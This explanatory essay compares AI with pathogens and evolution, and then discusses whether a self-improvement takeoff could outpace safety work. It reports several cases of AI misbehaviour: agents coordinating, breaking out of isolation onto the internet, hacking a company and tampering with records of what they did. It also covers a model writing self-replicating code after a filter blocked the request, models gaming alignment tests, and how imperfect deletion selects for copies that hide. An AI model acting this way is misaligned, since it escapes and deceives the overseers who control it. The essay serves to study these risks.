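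A parasite could infect a host only if both could perform the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts got no extra reward for performing harder functions. Even so, the hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

Hosts could escape their parasites by switching to a function that the parasites couldn't perform. But the parasites tended to keep their old functions as they gained new ones, and often ended up with four or five. A host that went back to an easy function was therefore still vulnerable, and the safe functions were usually the harder ones. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up much less complex.

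At the start, the parasites reproduced in about a third of the time the hosts took and had twice as many mutations per copy, so they had about five and a half times as many mutations in the same period. They still died out in 12 of the 50 populations, nearly always after the hosts had evolved one of the harder functions.

This world is very artificial, since the researchers decided how much a parasite could steal and what would keep it out. It still shows that complexity can be a defence, and that faster evolution doesn't guarantee that the parasite wins.

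### Why most hosts survive

A pathogen that kills its hosts uses up the only thing it can live on. The epidemic counterpart to k in a nuclear chain reaction is R0, the average number of hosts that each infected host infects in a population with no immunity. If R0 is below 1, the disease dies out.

Suppose R0 is 3 when hosts are at their normal density and falls in proportion as they become scarcer. Once more than two-thirds of the hosts have died, each infection causes, on average, less than one new infection. The disease then fades away while almost a third of the hosts are still alive.

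McCallum and colleagues cite a review that could attribute only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to infectious disease. They think the true share is higher, because a pathogen leaves little evidence once its host is extinct and most extinctions have several causes.

Pathogens can get around the protection that low host density gives in several ways. The most important is a reservoir, another species that tolerates the pathogen and keeps spreading it while the vulnerable species declines. Some fungi can also survive for long periods outside any host. If a disease spreads through sex, host density may not matter much, because hosts seek each other out.

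Tasmanian devils have a contagious cancer that may work this way, since they spread it by biting and bite a lot when they mate. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper about the disease, warned that it could drive the devils to extinction, but also reported no known case of a pathogen wiping out its only host species. The devils have since evolved rapidly in genes linked to resistance.

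### The trade-off between virulence and transmission

Roy Anderson and Robert May argued that natural selection favours whichever strain of a pathogen spreads most, and that doing some harm can help it spread. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host may be more infectious, though it also kills the host sooner. *Death is overrated* credits them with replacing biologists' long-held belief that pathogens always become milder over time, because a dead host can't spread anything.

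*Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* expresses this trade-off in a formula, which in its simplest form is:

R0 = β / (δ + γ)

Here β is the rate at which an infected host infects others, δ is the extra death rate that the disease causes (its virulence), and γ is the recovery rate. The trade-off arises because β tends to rise with δ. Here are three invented strains, each with a recovery rate of 0.1 a day:

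| Strain | New infections a day (β) | Extra death rate a day (δ) | Average length of infection | R0 | Share of infected hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.15 | 0 | 10 days | 1.5 | 0% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 days | 2 | 50% |
| Severe | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 days | 1 | 83% |

The medium strain spreads best, and it kills half the hosts it infects. The trade-off therefore limits how deadly a pathogen becomes, but the pathogen may still kill many of its hosts.

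The classic example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control its European rabbits. The first strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected and, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, reduced the rabbit population by more than 90%. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains had taken over within two years. They still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

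The rabbits also evolved, and by the 1990s most wild rabbits recovered easily from the original strain, as *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes. According to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, their resistance probably then favoured more virulent strains, so the virus did not keep getting milder.

Other diseases provide less evidence. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* calls HIV one of the few cases where researchers have demonstrated the trade-off, and says that such demonstrations are notoriously difficult. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* says that experiments have failed to confirm the older idea of a universal trend towards harmlessness.

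### New hosts and extinctions

The myxoma virus came from the tapeti, a South American rabbit in which it causes little more than a lump on the skin. Some of the virus's proteins had evolved to suppress the tapeti's immune system just enough for the virus to persist. When people introduced the virus to European rabbits, which had never been exposed to it and had no defence against it, the same proteins overwhelmed their immune systems. The virus could therefore kill European rabbits without having evolved to do so.

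The worst wildlife diseases often start when a pathogen reaches hosts that didn't evolve alongside it. A fungus that seems to have lived alongside European bats for millennia has wiped out bats across parts of North America, where scientists first detected it in 2006.

The largest documented case is chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of frogs and other amphibians that is almost always caused by one species of fungus. People carried the fungus out of Asia, partly through the trade in live amphibians. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, found that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, of which 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild. The fungus infects many species, some of which tolerate it well enough to act as reservoirs.

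Researchers dispute which species the disease affected and how many. Lambert and Womack (2020), in a *Comment* on the paper, called the data and methods behind the figure of 501 deficient. In their *Response to Comment* (2020), Scheele and colleagues defended their use of expert judgement, which they said was essential for species that declined before anyone discovered the fungus. Even a much smaller total would leave the fungus exceptionally destructive.

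Disasters like these give a misleading picture of what usually happens when a pathogen meets a new host, because nobody records the pathogens that die out straight away. In *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) could count these failures because they used a simulation, Avida. They took pathogens from early in the simulation and released them into the same community at a much later stage. Most had almost no effect. About 1% of the releases changed host diversity substantially, and the worst reduced it by 32%. Strona and colleagues could not predict which releases would have large effects.

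### Three meanings of "outcompete"

The claim that simple pathogens outcompete complex hosts could mean that the pathogens copy themselves faster, harm their hosts, or replace them.

| Case | Does it copy faster? | Does it harm the host? | Does it replace the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegelman's short RNA | Yes, 15 times as fast as the full viral RNA | No, it can't infect bacteria | No, it replaces only the longer RNA |
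| Myxoma virus in tapetis | Yes | Barely | No |
| Myxoma virus in European rabbits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chytrid fungus in frogs | Yes | Yes, sometimes to extinction | No |
| Parasites in Stringmol | Yes | Yes | Briefly, and then they die out |

Pathogens nearly always reproduce faster than their hosts, but the difference in speed is a poor guide to how much harm they cause. The myxoma virus multiplies far faster than both tapetis and European rabbits, but it is deadly only to European rabbits.

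A parasite can harm its host without being able to replace it. To replace its host permanently, a parasite would have to survive without it, and a virus can't even make its own proteins. A fungus that wipes out a frog species doesn't take over the frogs' role of eating insects.

A pathogen can help another animal replace the host, though. Ecologists call this "parasite-mediated apparent competition". A common species carries a disease that does it little harm and passes it to a rarer species that is much more vulnerable. *Contact with Domestic Dogs Increases Pathogen Exposure in Endangered African Wild Dogs* describes the threat to wild dogs this way.

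This may have happened on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where black rats arrived in 1899 and the two native species of rat apparently died out within a decade. McCallum and colleagues report that museum specimens of the native rats contain traces of a blood parasite common in black rats, but only those caught after the black rats arrived. People on the island at the time also saw large numbers of sick native rats. If the parasite did kill the native rats, the black rats took their place.

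## Whether the pathogen analogy holds for AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI could become dangerous long before it was as intelligent as people. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. One of their examples is the rabies virus, which alters mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread.

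They call an AI system evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which people use it can undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider human-level general intelligence an arbitrary threshold and think a more critical milestone may be the complexity at which AI can evolve to become still more complex.

An AI system that copies itself could harm people without intending to. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the basic problem is that AI and people share resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually take some that people need to survive. If a system running on one chip doubled every week unchecked, it would occupy about a million chips after 20 weeks. Müller and colleagues use cyanobacteria as a biological precedent, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable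 AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. These photosynthetic microbes changed the Earth's atmosphere so much that most of the planet became hostile to earlier organisms.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an earlier version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only the three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems already loosely meet all three, because companies sell many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever sells best.

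Hendrycks expected competition between companies to select which AI agents become common. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can do everything the others can, plus some profitable illegal things, so they tend to win business, and other companies imitate them. After many rounds, the most common agents would be good at deceiving people and gaining power.

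Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behavior spreads them at others' expense. The lancet liver fluke, for example, infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

He also argued that AIs could evolve extremely fast, because how much a population evolves depends on the number of generations, and millions of AI generations might fit into a human lifetime.

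Müller and colleagues put more weight on who does the selecting. In a breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems count as successful and which get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and selection favors whatever helps them persist. An old example is Tierra, a simulation in which programs competed for memory and processor time without anyone setting them a goal. Parasites evolved that used other programs' copying code, as they did in Stringmol. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared.

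Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they don't consider it safe. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the organism escape from the farm. AI companies select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape.

### How imperfect control selects for evasion

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the rest to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect evolvable AI to develop resistance in the same way to any control that isn't completely effective.

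Suppose a million copies of a system have spread across the internet, and one copy in 10,000 has an inherited difference that helps it hide. Each week, security software deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide. The survivors then multiply back to a million.

| Week | Copies that can hide, before deletion | Copies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 98.8% |
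| 3 | 20% | 89% |
| 4 | 93% | 54% |

The software is as good at finding copies as it was at the start, but it has already removed the ones it finds easily, so those that remain are harder for it to find. This is why Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction.

The example assumes that nobody updates the security software for a month and that copies differ in ways their own copies inherit. If all million copies were identical, the software would keep deleting 99% of them every week.

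### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that poodle breeding meets them too. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and the more intelligent designers decide what to change and keep, the less reason there is to expect selfish results. AI companies also borrow ideas from one another and replace whole designs at once, so AI systems don't have the separate lines of descent on which natural selection works best.

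Boudry extended this reply to the newer paper, first in an essay and then in a commentary in the same journal as the original. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes three main points.

Today's AI is domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers select for helpful, obedient systems. Müller and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine is getting closer to an ecosystem, but people chose the tests that determined which of its agents reproduced. Selecting for ability also doesn't automatically make a system harder to control, and it hasn't done so in decades of work on stronger chess programs.

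**Defenders have contained computer viruses for decades.** A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but security companies update their software long before it has infected every computer. Boudry expects a similar arms race with feral AI (AI that has escaped human control and reproduces on its own), with obedient AI systems helping to hunt it down.

Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Boudry therefore thinks that even feral AI wouldn't end the world, unless it improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

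The domestication argument describes the leading labs' models well, but it is less convincing for openly available models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues say these look more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, and that breeders with different tastes select for different traits. That makes it unlikely that all AI will turn selfish, but a single escaped lineage could still cause serious harm.

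Domestication isn't always permanent. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domesticated species have repeatedly established themselves in the wild. One of Boudry's readers commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors' breeding limits what they can become. An escaped AI might similarly keep much of its trained behavior for a time.

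The record of computer viruses is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. As he and Friederich note in their paper, most computer viruses don't vary when they copy themselves, so defenders have mainly been competing with human programmers who write each new version. Defenders have kept up, which is encouraging, but this is only weak evidence of how they would do against programs that evolved.

### The rejoinder

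In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want governments to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm caused by doing without a technology. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. But he accepts that a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks might be reasonable.

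The more specific disagreement is over whether breeders can tell what they are breeding. Müller and colleagues argue that as AI gets more complex, people will have to judge it by its behaviour alone, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

Unlike a badly bred dog, a flawed AI system can be copied many times. If a system fails dangerously once in a million tasks and its developer tests it on 10,000, the test has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If customers then give copies of the system a billion tasks, the copies will fail dangerously about a thousand times.

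They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variation. Boudry thinks that today's models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mimic an owl's eyes leaves more offspring if the trick works, but fooling a user has no effect on a language model's future copies. Labs also train against deception when they notice it.

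A model's deception today has probably not evolved to help it reproduce. But training against the deception that people notice is imperfect control, and by the argument about antibiotics, it could favour deception that they don't notice.

Müller and colleagues add that some AI systems can already copy themselves, which evolution in the wild would require. Researchers have reported several that did so without explicit instructions, though Müller and colleagues concede that these systems did not evolve the ability.

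Both sides would still ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry even thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody wants it to. The two sides now disagree mostly about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be.

### Language models that reproduce

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) tested whether language models can evolve. The experiment began with a model that had memorised a short program and was about 1/500 the size of a small commercial model. When the model recites the program, a sealed computing environment runs it, and the program builds and trains a new model to recite the same program. The program is in effect the model's genome, and mistakes in reciting it are mutations.

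Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first of these programs while working as Hintze's coding assistant. When Hintze asked the model directly for such a program, its provider's content filter blocked the request. Seven other models, including five leading commercial ones, also wrote working programs.

Most mutations were fatal, because nearly any change to a program breaks it. To see whether selection could improve a poor replicator, Hintze designed a model that copied its program perfectly only 5.5% of the time, and added settings that a mutation could change without breaking anything. A hundred of these models each received the same amount of computing. Whatever a model didn't use for its own training went to producing offspring, so accurate models that needed little computing to train left the most descendants. After 16 generations, the models copied themselves perfectly 92% of the time. Two mutations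 caused the improvement, each by disabling two of the settings.

But when Hintze chose parents only by how quickly they reproduced, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Selection could also produce a useful skill. One lineage carried instructions for a simple game in which a player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 107 generations, which took 75 minutes on one chip, it played perfectly.

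Anything that selection didn't preserve decayed. A lineage that carried 100 facts had errors in 26 of them after 300 generations. The resources needed to copy another lineage fell by a factor of more than 20,000, partly because it lost its attention layer, the component that lets a transformer relate different parts of a text.

### Why perfect copying stops evolution

The models described so far rebuilt their offspring by training them. Hintze also tried models that copied their weights (the numbers set during training) and changed a few at random. These populations improved only slightly at the game. At the highest mutation rate, most populations accumulated so many errors that they died out.

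Twelve populations escaped this fate, each because a mutation turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which computers ignore. Every later copy was exact. These models took over because none of their offspring had a fatal mutation, but with no variation left, they also stopped evolving. Hintze then gave no offspring to any model identical to its parent, and all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

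Organisms can't eliminate copying errors. Selection usually lowers their mutation rates, but chance and the time and energy that accurate copying takes keep the rates above zero. Software, however, is easiest to copy exactly. An AI that escaped and spread by copying its own file could therefore be a serious nuisance without evolving, and the security software in the earlier example would keep working.

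Hintze's result is the strongest evidence against expecting escaped AI to evolve quickly, though it comes from models with about 11,000 weights. Hintze also describes, but did not test, a route in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy on text that it has inherited and altered. Müller and colleagues expect AI to pass on learned improvements of this kind. They also think a language model could work out which abilities would help it survive and look for suitable code online, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

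An AI that chose its own changes could evolve quickly, because it wouldn't have to wait for lucky mutations. But it would need to understand what to change. The more it relied on that understanding, the less it would resemble a virus, and the less it would support the idea that a simple system is enough.

In Hintze's last experiment, a real language model, though one of the smallest available, taught a newly created model by generating text for it to learn from. After two days on a powerful chip, the new model could recite the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Raising 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger than this one, so for now the models small enough to reproduce by teaching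 can't write the program that does this.

Hintze is more worried about tiny models. He thinks someone could already use selection to produce a small replicator that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

### Testing whether a system can evolve

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use as a rule, because many systems fall somewhere between them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

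- The system can start new copies of itself without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later copies.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success in avoiding deletion.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

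Developers of powerful agents would keep lineage records, as breeders do, of every change to a system's prompts, memory, tools and weights. They could release a system only if it met fixed conditions. It could not obtain its own cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke each version, and would have to test beforehand that it could be shut down in unfamiliar circumstances.

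These conditions are specific enough for an inspector to check. The list of properties is less precise because it gives no threshold for any of them. Counting properties could put Hintze's models in the same class as an ordinary AI office assistant. Hintze's models have the first four properties and lack only access to the outside world. An assistant that saves notes, browses the web and that satisfied users copy might also have four, lacking only the ability to copy itself unaided.

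A measurement closer to the epidemic number R0 would help. Hintze counts an offspring only if it can reproduce in turn, and records how often copies are exact. With the same figures for an agent in a realistic test, regulators could see whether each copy led to more than one working copy and whether inherited changes lasted. An agent that met only the first condition could still be dangerous, but it would need to meet both to evolve.

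### Comparing AI with pathogens, feature by feature

| Feature of pathogens | Closest counterpart in AI | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cells supply the machinery for copying | People supply the computers, electricity and software | Yes |
| The pathogen has an easier job than the host | An escaped system only has to keep running and spread, while people have to protect everything they rely on | Yes |
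| Generations are short | Copying a file is quick, but training a capable new model is slow | Only for exact copies |
| Mutations are frequent | Copies are exact unless something changes them | No |
| New hosts may have no defences | Existing security may not stop a new kind of agent, but people can update it | Partly |
| The pathogen spreads less as hosts become scarce | The system spreads less as usable computers become scarce | Yes, but this doesn't protect people |
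| The pathogen can't live without a host | AI can't yet maintain its own hardware | For now |

The first two features explain how something simple can do a lot of damage, and both apply well to AI. An escaped AI wouldn't need to know how to build a data centre, just as a virus doesn't need its own machinery for making proteins.

Pathogens keep ahead of their hosts' defences because they have short generations and mutate often. These traits apply poorly to AI. An AI can make exact copies quickly or varied ones slowly, but Hintze found no way for a capable model to make varied copies quickly without using a lot of resources.

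Boudry's point that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts depends on what counts as the host. A pathogen spreads more slowly as its hosts become scarce, which protects those that remain. An escaped AI's hosts would be computers, so it would stop spreading if it filled them all, but a shortage of people wouldn't slow it down directly. People would be more like the microbes that couldn't live with oxygen, harmed by a process that didn't depend on them.

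People maintain the power stations and replace the chips that AI systems depend on, so a system that harmed people badly enough would eventually fail too. But that could happen much too late to help. Natural selection would favor the system that spread fastest this month, even if it ruined the electricity supply next year.

An escaped AI could have reservoirs, as the chytrid fungus does in frogs that tolerate it. Even if people removed the AI from every important computer, it could return from a neglected server whose owner hadn't noticed it.

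People also have defenses that rabbits lacked against myxomatosis. Rabbit populations could adapt only as resistant rabbits were born, but people can disconnect computers, study a captured copy of the AI and share a fix worldwide within days.

### What kind of danger the analogy supports

The analogy gives good support to the claim that AI could be harmful before it is intelligent. Biology has many examples of harm without intelligence, and this kind of harm does not depend on cells or DNA. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier discussion of robots that reproduce and evolve, similarly argued that such robots could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if they cooperated like ants or wasps.

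The pathogen analogy gives much less support to the claim that a takeoff could begin before AI is intelligent. Pathogens often succeed by staying simple, while a takeoff needs a process that keeps adding ability. When selection rewarded copying that was fast or used few resources, Spiegelman's RNA lost most of its length and one of Hintze's lineages lost its attention layer.

Copying and self-improvement are also separate. A 2022 essay, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, says recursive self-improvement could cause problems but "is not replication". A lab could go through ten generations of better AI without any system copying itself, and an escaped program could make a billion copies that are no better than the original.

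Evolution can increase complexity. It produced people, and in the Avida experiments parasites drove their hosts to evolve harder functions. An AI that security companies were hunting would be in a similar position to those hosts, so each improvement in security might favour a more capable AI. This is the best argument for a takeoff in the wild. But the pressure would favour skill at hiding and breaking into computers, which isn't the same as skill at AI research, and the AI would be competing with defenders who could improve their own systems deliberately.

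Selection for ability at AI research is much more likely in a lab than in an ecosystem, because people in a lab can reward that ability directly, as they already do in AIDE². A takeoff is therefore more likely to come from a lab, although a harmful parasite is more likely to come from an ecosystem.

Müller and colleagues' milestone, the complexity at which AI can evolve to become even more complex, would connect the two if AI reached it outside a lab. Nobody knows how complex that is. Hintze's models could reproduce, vary and adapt, but he describes what evolved as very small, narrow machines. Müller and colleagues think current trends in AI resemble the great transitions in the history of life, such as from single cells to animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) replies that the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence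 of another transition.

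## Whether a takeoff could start before its effects are understood

If a takeoff is more likely to begin in a lab than in the wild, whether it comes too early depends mostly on the people who run the lab. They would need to understand what their systems were about to produce, or wait until they did. The case for expecting them to do neither has three premises:

1. AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable by more than it speeds up safety research and public institutions.
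2. Tests don't reveal the danger in time.
3. Competition stops anyone from waiting.

A lab that knew its safety work had fallen behind could wait for it to catch up, and an alarming enough test result might persuade rivals to wait too. The case therefore depends on all three premises. It also depends on the assumptions that a shortage of chips, data or ideas doesn't stall self-improvement first, and that the AI systems don't refuse to take part.

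### Whether safety work would fall behind

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's efforts to understand and respond.

AI could speed up safety research and still let it fall further behind capability research. If AI took over 90% of capability research and 50% of safety research, and did its share almost instantly, capability research would run ten times as fast as before and safety research only twice as fast.

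Nobody has measured how much of technical safety research or capability research AI can speed up, but both consist largely of code and experiments, so AI may speed them up about equally. People have to deliberate for themselves, however, if they want to stay in charge. A board that takes a month to decide whether to go ahead will still take about a month when AI advances as much in that month as it used to in a year.

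Chan and colleagues distinguish work done on computers from work that isn't. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI might design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Public institutions are probably the slowest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

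Faster progress could also mean a larger jump in ability from one release to the next. People have learned a lot about AI from systems that could misbehave but were too weak to do much damage, and Ord worries that RSI would remove this opportunity. If a company releases a model every six months and progress runs ten times as fast, each release brings what used to be five years of progress. The company could release models ten times as often instead, but people would have less than three weeks with each one before the next.

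A single flawed system might shape all its successors. Ord worries that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later AI, for example through the training data or code it writes for the next one. It might also corrupt them unintentionally. Scribner reports that researchers have seen unwanted traits pass from one model to another through training data. If each generation has a 2% chance of introducing a flaw that nobody catches and all later generations inherit, the chance of at least one such flaw over 20 generations is about a third. Those 20 generations would take ten years at one every six months, but less than two years at one a month.

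People might catch such flaws by checking the work, but Chan and colleagues expect people to get worse at checking as they do less of the research themselves, because they will lose expertise and have fewer chances to notice problems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that illustrates the kind of behavior people might need to catch. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

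These agents weren't building a successor, and people did find out what they had done. But agents that can do this during a test could also interfere with a training run.

AI progress is therefore likely to outrun laws and company decisions. It is much less clear that it will outrun technical safety research.

### Whether tests would reveal the danger in time

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the assessment for cybersecurity specialists, the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that went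 unnoticed for eleven months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Relying on that experience is reasonable while each model resembles the last, but less so as the jumps between models grow. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

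METR published an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

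The review was fairly lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any of their conclusions.

The stated reason for the low risk rating matters more here than the rating itself. If a model is safe because its goals are good, a more capable model trained in the same way may be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason stops applying as models improve, and RSI would make this happen sooner.

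Outside auditors can't easily provide firmer evidence, because they don't have reliable tests either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to game those tests. Cotra therefore thinks talk of auditing and verifying safety claims is premature.

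Even good reviews can take months. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date, and its review of the section on automated research after 113 days. If AI progress were ten times as fast, 113 days would contain about three years of progress at the old pace.

Companies also use their best research systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. It helps when companies voluntarily give outside reviewers access, but METR's study of Anthropic's speed-up showed that a company can still redact most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative.

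Tests and monitoring have revealed plenty of misbehaviour, so people probably won't be completely surprised. It is harder to judge how serious the misbehaviour is and whether the next model will be worse, so a lab could have many warnings and still not know whether it was safe to continue.

### Whether competition would stop anyone from waiting

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

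Companies have similar reasons not to wait. According to Amodei, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that is three months behind might catch up at today's pace, but if the leader's progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of today's progress. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, which would give each lab another reason to reach that speed first.

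Chan and colleagues warn that if one state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. An intelligence explosion could therefore be dangerous before it produced anything superhuman, because other countries would react to what they expected it to produce.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

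This could work well for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing test results. It is less likely to work for waiting, because a company that waits gives up some of its lead, and Amodei says the method works best for the leading company. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Companies do sometimes wait despite competition. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. But competition seems to keep such delays short.

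### What the companies' own rules require

A company could make waiting easier by deciding in advance when it would wait. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all include policy thresholds for AI research.

| Company | Ability named | Main test | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
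| Anthropic, lower threshold | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Software and research tasks, and the judgement of staff | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Fitting two years' progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Measured or projected growth in effective training compute | Still stronger security |
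| OpenAI, "High" | Helping every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Coding and research tasks, followed by closer study | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Superhuman research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Direct tests of research ability, or the pace of progress | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
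| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speeding up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | Research tasks, with alert levels set below the threshold | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same | The strictest security of the six, and the same review |

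All six refer to either a kind of worker that AI can replace or a speed. None refers to the feedback threshold, so a lab could cross it without triggering anything. Stronger security mostly protects a model from theft and does little to reduce the risk that the company loses control of its own use of the model.

OpenAI's speed test would also give a late warning. It requires improvements like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, to take about four weeks, a fifth of the time they used to take, and that pace has to last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The alternative test, for a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI recognised such an agent.

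By November 2026, OpenAI had added a required review before a model moved from research to use by its staff. It had also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in its August risk report. The timing was awkward because METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

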